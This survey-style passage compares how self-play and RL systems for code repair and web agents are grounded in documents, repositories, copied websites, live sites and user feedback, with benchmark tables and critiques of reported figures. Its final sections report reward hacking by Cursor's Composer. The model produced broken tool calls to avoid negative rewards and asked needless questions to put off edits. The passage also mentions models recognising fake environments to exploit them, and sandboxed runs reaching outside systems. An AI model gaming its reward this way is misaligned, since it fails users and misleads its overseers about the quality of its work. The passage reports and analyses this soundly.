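Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make that change. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured how this limitation affects training. Their proposer can edit a short, correct Python program in any way, and the solver uses the test results to repair it.

The benchmark tests repairs of the same 127 programs with bugs from four sources: small mistakes that annotators inserted into correct programs, faulty programs that a language model wrote and annotators edited, and unedited mistakes by a weaker and a stronger model. During ordinary self-play, the solver kept getting better at fixing the proposer's bugs, but its benchmark results rose and then fell, most clearly on the two sources with human edits.

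Anchored Self-Play adds 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources but from different programs. The solver practises on some of them. The proposer also gets a bonus when its change resembles the reference bugs more than its recent changes did, as measured by a separate model that turns each change into a list of numbers. The percentages of bugs repaired were:

| Training | Inserted by people | Edited by people | Weaker model's mistakes | Stronger model's mistakes | Average |
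|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored, references from people only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 34.4 |
| Anchored, references from models only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 32.0 |
| Anchored, all references | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The printed average for references from people only doesn't match the scores in its row, which average 32.0. With all references, most of the improvement came on mistakes that language models had made. The gain on bugs that people inserted was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 programs.

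The two uses of the reference bugs worked best together. Using them only for practice gave an average of 29.5%, and using them only for the bonus gave 30.9%. Even 50 reference bugs helped. But the references came from the same four sources as the test, so the experiment shows how to steer self-play towards a known target more than how to make bugs realistic in general. The bugs "inserted by people" were also deliberate mistakes by annotators, which may differ from those programmers make by accident.

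Even a realistic bug gives GRPO no training signal if every attempted repair succeeds or every one fails. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts to repair bugs written by its proposer. Only 13 groups contained both successes and failures, while 47 contained only failures. A frozen teacher, a different model with better results on software tasks, solved 17 of those 47 at least once in four attempts. Its successful repairs could supply a signal that the solver's own attempts lacked.

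SWE-growth starts from 101 real software issues that developers have resolved. It restores each project to its repaired state and has a proposer add a new bug. A solver first learns to imitate a teacher's repairs on some tasks it always fails. It then trains with GRPO on tasks it sometimes solves but the teacher solves more often. The proposer earns a reward when its bug is suitable for either kind of training.

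| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL, reimplemented | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| The same with a teacher | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| Imitation of the teacher on about 6,800 collected tasks | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| The teacher itself | 38.5 | 42.1 |

The 1.4-point gain on SWE-bench Pro from self-play without a teacher is about as large as the variation between evaluations, and some of it came from imitating another model, Kimi K3, before self-play began. This shows that using real repositories doesn't guarantee a large improvement. It doesn't refute the earlier 7.8-point gain, because Liang and colleagues used a different solver and trained on a much smaller scale than Wei and colleagues.

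A teacher can help a solver without being better than it overall. With a teacher that solved only 192 of 688 tasks, the solver improved from 195 to 208. A teacher much stronger than the usual one, with a score of 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, produced a slightly worse solver than the usual teacher did, at 31.1%. Using 1,000 real issues instead of 101 raised the best score on SWE-bench Pro from 32.0% to 33.3% but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench from 17.5% to 16.1%.

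### Which parts the material grounds

Documents and repositories do count as external grounding, but for different parts of training:

| System | Tasks | Execution context | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Questions from a passage | None beyond the prompt | An answer the proposer takes from the passage |
| Search Self-Play | Questions built around supplied answers | A search tool and documents | The supplied answers |
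| Dr. Zero and SearchMaster | Questions from documents the proposer finds | A search tool and documents | Answers the proposer takes from the documents |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Changes to real code | The repository and its software | The repository's own tests |
| Anchored Self-Play | Changes to supplied programs, plus reference bugs | A Python interpreter | Supplied tests, plus the proposer's bonus for resemblance |
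| SWE-growth | Changes to projects with resolved issues | The repository and its software | The issues' tests |

The teacher in SWE-growth adds another outside input, an example to imitate rather than a task or a reward. Repositories provide the most complete grounding of these materials, because the same project supplies code to break, a place to run it and a way to judge the repair. SPICE's passages fail the contact test because they don't change in response to what the solver does.

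A document can be independent of the policy and still be wrong. Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1987, but it opened in 1978. Six of the solver's eight answers are 1978 and two are 1987. SPICE rewards answers that match the document, and it subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so each 1978 answer gets an advantage of −0.25 and each 1987 answer gets +0.75. The update makes the false date more likely, whereas a majority vote would have reinforced the true one. The proposer earns 0.82 for this question, but would earn 0.04 if all eight answers were 1978. Errors in documents therefore do most harm where the solver's answers already vary.

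The same error affects a search agent differently because the agent can open the passage. Rewarding the answer 1987 teaches it mainly to find and report what documents contain. SearchMaster's check can catch a proposer that misreads its sources, but it can't catch a false statement in the sources themselves. The agent may also learn to trust an unreliable source over a better one from the same search.

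In a repository, the original code and its tests determine what counts as a correct repair. If a shop's software rounds prices the wrong way and a test expects the wrong price, a solver that corrects the rounding loses its reward. Tests that cover too little let a faulty repair earn the full reward.

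## Do live applications count as external grounding?

A live application is a running program, such as an online shop or an email service, rather than the code in a repository. It responds to every action, and it also changes independently of the agent as other people use it and its owners update it. Developers use live applications in four ways: they invent tasks about them, build copies of them, have agents act in them, and derive rewards from them.

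### One order, four uses

Suppose an agent has to order the cheapest kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres.

If an online shop is only the subject of a training environment, a language model reads about such shops and writes a small program that simulates one, with a database of kettles and functions for searching and ordering. The names and prices may be real, but the model's code determines what happens when the agent places an order, and a model also writes the check for whether the agent succeeded.

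If the developers copy a particular online shop, a coding agent rebuilds its pages, filters and checkout, so the layout and the order of the steps come from the original. The products may be invented. If the task is to buy a certain kettle, a program checks whether the copy's database now contains an order for it.

If the agent uses the live shop, the search returns the kettles and prices currently listed, and the cheapest kettle may sell out before the agent reaches the checkout. The developers can't see the shop's database, so a second language model usually judges from screenshots whether the agent succeeded.

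A customer can also supply the reward. For example, if she asks for a kettle and the agent orders one, the training system records whether she keeps or returns it.

| Use of the shop | Task | Execution context | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Written by a model, partly from real data | Code written by a model | A check or grading criteria written by a model |
| Model to copy | Written by a model for the copy | A rebuilt version of the shop | A check on the copy's database or the agent's answer |
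| Place to act | Written by a model that has explored the shop | The shop | A language model's judgement |
| Source of the reward | A customer's request | The shop | The customer's response |

All four pass the contact test if sandboxed code counts as external. The response comes from the application itself only in the last two.

### Real subjects and real data

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its subjects from descriptions of real services that agents can connect to through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), documentation of software tools, and the product requirement documents that companies write before building software. For each subject, a research agent searches the web for suitable data and saves them as a database, which it then extends over several rounds. A coding agent then writes functions that read and change the database, and tests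 for those functions.

The pipeline keeps a function if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. This rule is lenient because a function can fail four tests in ten and still be kept, and the agent that wrote the function also wrote the tests. The pipeline produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 functions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did the research and wrote the code and the tasks.

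The system writes tasks in two ways. In the first, it picks a chain of functions at random, favouring functions that need an earlier one's output. For the kettle, the chain might search for products, look up one product's capacity and place an order. The system runs the chain, and a model writes a request that the chain would fulfil and criteria for grading it. During training, a language model judges each criterion, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it meets them all. In the second method, a model writes a harder request and a Python program that solves it, then a script that checks an agent's answer or the final state of the database. With both methods, another agent tries the task five times, and the system keeps the task only if at least two attempts succeed.

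The trained models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, first imitated 40,000 records of a ByteDance model at work and then practised on 5,000 tasks with GRPO. The comparison includes the similarly named Agent World Model, whose applications GPT-5 invented from website names:

| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Agent World Model, 8B | 2.4 | 40.0 | 34.4 |
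| Agent-World, 8B | 8.9 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4 | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Agent World Model, 14B | 5.1 | 42.4 | 39.0 |
| Agent-World, 14B | 13.3 | 55.8 | 60.9 |

The paper reports average τ²-bench scores of 61.8 and 65.4 for Agent-World. These match the average of only two of the test's three parts, while the other models' figures average all three. The table here averages all three for Agent-World too. On that basis, Agent-World still scores well above the models it started from, but its 8-billion-weight version scores below Qwen3-235B (58.5), which the paper claims it clearly outperforms.

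Training on more environments raised the average score over four parts of these benchmarks from 18.4 with no environments to 38.5 with all of them, though the score rose more slowly after the first 500 environments. The researchers then ran two more rounds in which a diagnosis agent studied the model's failures and the system wrote new tasks to address them. On the database part of MCP-Mark, the larger model's score rose from 29.5 to 36.3 after the first round and to 38.1 after the second.

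None of these runs replaces the real data with invented data while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell what the web contributed. The ByteDance model's records may explain much of the gain. Outside material enters only while the system builds or extends an environment. Once training starts, ordering a kettle changes a row in a stored file, so the result doesn't depend on whether the real shop is still open.

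### A website rebuilt from screenshots

VeriEnv, which Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) present in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, copies particular websites. A coding agent built on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a website and writes its pages, the program behind them and a database. The agent then tests the copy in a browser and fixes what doesn't work. Making a copy and writing its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

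A screenshot shows only what a page displays, so the coding agent has to design a new database and fill it with records it creates. The researchers nevertheless describe this as cloning a site with its database.

It also writes a library of Python functions that read the database directly. A language model pairs each task with a short validation program that uses the library. In one example from a copied apartment site, the task is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and name the first one and its rent. The program runs the same search through the library and gets "Reed-Hill Apartments", and the final check requires the agent's answer to include that name. The agent has no access to the library, so it has to find the name through the web pages.

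Chae and colleagues built 149 sites with about 7,400 tasks. Four graduate students examined a small sample, 15 cases each. The sites' functions worked in 90% of their tests, with search the least reliable at 81%. They found 90% of the tasks possible but only 76% of the automatic checks correct. Most of the faulty checks came from resets that filled the database with new random records, so the stored answer no longer matched and even an exact check against it could be wrong. This fault probably rejects good attempts more often than it accepts bad ones, and rerunning the validation program corrects it.

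In a separate count, 39 of 136 sites failed, often because the coding agent left out a script to start the server or because task generation didn't work. The researchers used the other 97 for training. They had each model attempt the tasks and then imitate its own successful attempts, so the check here selects training examples rather than providing a reward for reinforcement learning.

On WebArena-Lite, a benchmark that runs its own versions of five kinds of website, success rose from 7.9% to 13.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 3.0% to 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. On 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, it rose from 13.2% to 20.5% for Qwen and from 11.4% to 24.6% for Llama. Neither test included any of the training sites. Llama did almost as well on the live sites, at 24.1%, when trained on a collection of existing agent datasets instead, although the researchers attribute this partly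 to overlap between those datasets and the test.

### Checking a copy against the original

VeriEnv's coding agent tests whether the buttons on the copied site work, but this doesn't establish that they do the same thing as the buttons on the real site.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, divide the work of copying an application among three agents. A planning agent researches the application on the web and writes a specification of its features, data and layout. A developer agent builds the copy. A testing agent operates every button and field, compares the results with the specification and reports differences until none remain. This catches the developer agent's departures from the specification but not mistakes in the specification itself, because the testing agent treats it as correct.

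The pipeline produced 94 web applications, chosen using statistics on occupations and software use. Developers can load any starting state into them, so one email application can open with an empty inbox or a large backlog. To create a task, one agent prepares the application's state before and after the work. A second agent writes the scoring program from the task and the two states, without seeing how the first agent made them. If one agent did both, the program might only check whether the solver followed that agent's procedure.

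After a short stage of imitating Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models by reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks in these applications and in desktop programs:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion weights, before | 54.5 | 40.8 |
| After | 62.1 | 44.5 |
| 397 billion weights, before | 62.2 | 54.0 |
| After | 72.6 | 56.0 |

WebArena is a better measure of what the models learned from the copied websites than OSWorld-Verified, which mostly tests desktop programs. The gains on WebArena were 3.7 and 2.0 points. Because WebArena also consists of copies, though different ones, these results show transfer from one set of copies to another but not to live sites.

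The paper argues that a wider range of applications brings gains that more data can't replace. With 3,000 recorded attempts, using 80 applications instead of ten gave a modest improvement. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the 80 applications gave a much larger improvement. No run used 6,000 attempts in ten applications, so the paper didn't test whether more data could make up for having fewer applications.

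*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies real websites and checks the copies against records of the originals. One agent explores a real site and records its pages, images and fonts, and what each action changes. The system builds the copy from these records. An independent verifier, which can't edit the code, then operates the finished copy and compares it with the records. When they differ, the builder repairs the copy if the records show what should have happened. Otherwise, the system returns to the real site to observe that part again.

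The separate verifier found faults that the builder had missed. The builder's own checks passed in 219 of 229 pairs of reports, but the verifier documented differences from the original in 39 pairs. One supposedly self-contained copy still loaded images from outside.

Xie and colleagues compared copies of five sites made by their system, WebAnything, with WebHarbor's copies, which people had built with the help of a coding agent. Three annotators judged which copy looked more like the original in 14 page states, without knowing which copy was which. They preferred WebAnything's in 12 cases and called the other two ties. But WebAnything's copies passed fewer tests of what they could do, such as submitting forms and changing records: 19 of 30, compared with 23 for WebHarbor's. On five other sites, WebAnything's copies passed 29 of 33 such tests and VeriEnv's passed 21.

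Qwen3.5-9B trained by imitating 5,856 recorded attempts in WebAnything's copies. Its successes on REAL, a set of simulated websites, rose from 22 to 31 out of 91. Its score on WebArena-Verified rose from 16.4% to 29.7%. The score for tasks that change something on a site rose from 10.5% to 42.0%, while the score for finding information fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. When the researchers ignored formatting mistakes in the answers, the trained model found the right information 32.3% of the time, but they didn't rescore the untrained model this way.

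They also trained the same model on 600 to 700 attempts from each of three sources. On 189 long web tasks, the average task scores were 11.7% with WebAnything's data, 7.8% with WebHarbor's and 7.5% with VeriEnv's. Training on closer copies may help more, but the sources differed in their tasks as well as their sites, and only one run in the whole comparison fully completed a task.

### Acting on the real site

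Microsoft's *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on transfer to live sites. Its models operate a web browser from screenshots by clicking, scrolling and typing. A teacher built on GPT-5.4 carries out tasks on live sites, and the Fara models learn to imitate the attempts that pass a set of checks, without practising on live sites themselves.

For each public website, a model explores the site, summarises what it offers and proposes tasks. While the teacher works on a task, another model plays the user and answers the teacher's questions. A separate model reads each question first, and if an answer could lead the teacher to register an account, pay, send a message or post in public, the system stops and discards the attempt. The teacher can find the cheapest kettle on a real shop's website and compare its capacity with others, but can't buy it.

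Three verifiers based on language models examine each finished attempt. The first writes grading criteria for the task, scores the steps against them, and rejects attempts that score below 0.8. The second rejects attempts with many unnecessary actions. The third rejects attempts that took an irreversible step without permission or made up personal details the user hadn't given.

For tasks that need an account or an irreversible step, Awadallah and colleagues built six copies of common kinds of application, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. They recorded people using the originals, had a coding agent write each copy, and corrected it over three to five rounds of human review. To check an attempt in a copy, the system compares the database before and after, row by row, and a language model judges whether the changes are the ones the task called for. They report that this judgement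 is more reliable than the judgement on live sites, and they prefer a copy whenever a task can run in one.

Even so, live websites supplied most of the material. They account for 60.0% of the training examples, and the copies account for 12.8%. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Model | WebVoyager (live sites) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | New tasks in the six copies |
|---|---|---|---|
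| Fara-7B, the previous version | 73.5 | 34.1 | 18.8 |
| Fara-1.5, 9B | 86.6 | 63.4 | 71.8 |
| The teacher | 93.4 | 83.4 | 79.4 |

Fara-7B had trained only on the open web, and its low score in the copies shows that this training did little to prepare it for applications behind a login. The newer model also had a stronger teacher and a different starting model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the environments.

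A further experiment comes closer to doing so. The researchers copied four of WebVoyager's sites (Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face). They trained one model on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, and another on the same data plus attempts in the four copies. On the live sites, the first model completed 73.4% of tasks and the second 83.4%. Practice in the copies helped on the real sites, despite their advertisements, delays and changed layouts. But the second model also had more training data in total, so a fair test of the copies would give the first model the same amount of extra data from elsewhere.

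On a live site, the pages the agent sees are fully external. The reward, or in Fara's case the decision to keep an attempt, is less clearly external. The judgement is independent because the policy can't change the judge, but the judge sees only what appeared on the screen and may misread it. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier system, PAE, that trains on real websites with a language model as judge. In their example, the agent never reaches the recipe it was supposed to find, but the judge accepts the attempt because the page contains related information.

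### What a copy loses and a live site lacks

GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and a live site may not stay the same between them. Suppose the shop has one suitable kettle left and eight attempts all take the right steps to order it. The first gets the kettle and a reward of 1, and the other seven find it sold out and get 0. The first has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the eight attempts were identical, the advantages would cancel out and the policy would learn nothing. If they differed in some irrelevant way, the update would favour whatever the first one happened to do. In a copy of the site, the system restores the kettle before every attempt.

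Wang, Lu and colleagues call real websites unsuitable for this kind of training for similar reasons. Sites require logins and limit requests, and outsiders can't set, inspect or restore their state. An untrained agent can also do damage by placing orders or sending messages to strangers. A sandbox reduces this danger, but training runs that developers meant to isolate have reached outside systems, so an agent's actual environment may extend beyond the one they designed.

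A copy of an application includes only what its makers thought to copy. The applications in CUA-Gym have no real login procedures, no connections to other companies' services, no delays and no rare server failures. Copies also become outdated as the original sites change. Xie and colleagues capture a site at one moment and haven't measured how quickly this happens to their versions.

Mistakes in a copy can be harder to notice than omissions, because the validation program may contain the same mistakes. Suppose a copied online shop sorts prices as text, so that a kettle for 100 pounds comes before one for 25. In a system like VeriEnv, the validation program may call the same sorting function, and it would record the 100-pound kettle as the cheapest. An agent that reads the prices and chooses the 25-pound kettle would get no reward, and so would learn to trust the faulty order.

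Such faults are common in generated sites. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found an average of 12.4 defects per site across 500 sites that a model had written from descriptions, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Automatic checks and repairs raised that share to 94.8%. But the checks test whether a site is consistent with itself, so a site that consistently does the wrong thing would pass.

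### Learning from a product's users

When a model trains on its users' responses, the reward also comes from outside the training system. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has reported training its Composer models this way. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online publication, dates the report to March 2026.

Cursor's usual training takes place in sandboxes that imitate a programmer's computer. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and then try tricks that earn more reward there. A simulated user would add another source of error. Cursor argues for training on real use because it requires simulating neither the environment nor the user.

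The editor records what users do after the agent has worked, and the company's software converts these records into rewards. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, and a new version can go out to users about every five hours. The short cycle matters because the rewards are based on answers from the version users had, so they become less relevant as training changes the model.

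According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, this training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages from users by 3.13%, and cut the delay before responses by 10.3%. The figures are the company's own. The gains are modest, but the model had already been through ordinary training.

Users' responses come from outside the system and carry information that the model's weights don't contain, such as whether an edit suits a particular project. But they are imperfect, because a programmer may keep an edit without noticing the bug in it, and a customer may keep the wrong kettle because returning it is a nuisance.

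The policy also found ways to raise its score without doing better work. According to the daily.dev summary, it learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls (faulty instructions to the editor's own functions), and it put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. To see how questions could raise the score, suppose a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. If users keep 40% of the edits for some kind of difficult request, an edit scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the policy does better by asking a question, even when the request is clear. Although the users are outside the system, the rule that turns their behaviour into a reward is part of it, so the policy can exploit that rule like any other.

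Training in a live application is the furthest from a system that generates its own tasks, environments and rewards, because users make the requests, provide the projects in which the agent works and judge the results. Only a developer with a popular product can train this way, and its users encounter the model's mistakes before the training can correct them.
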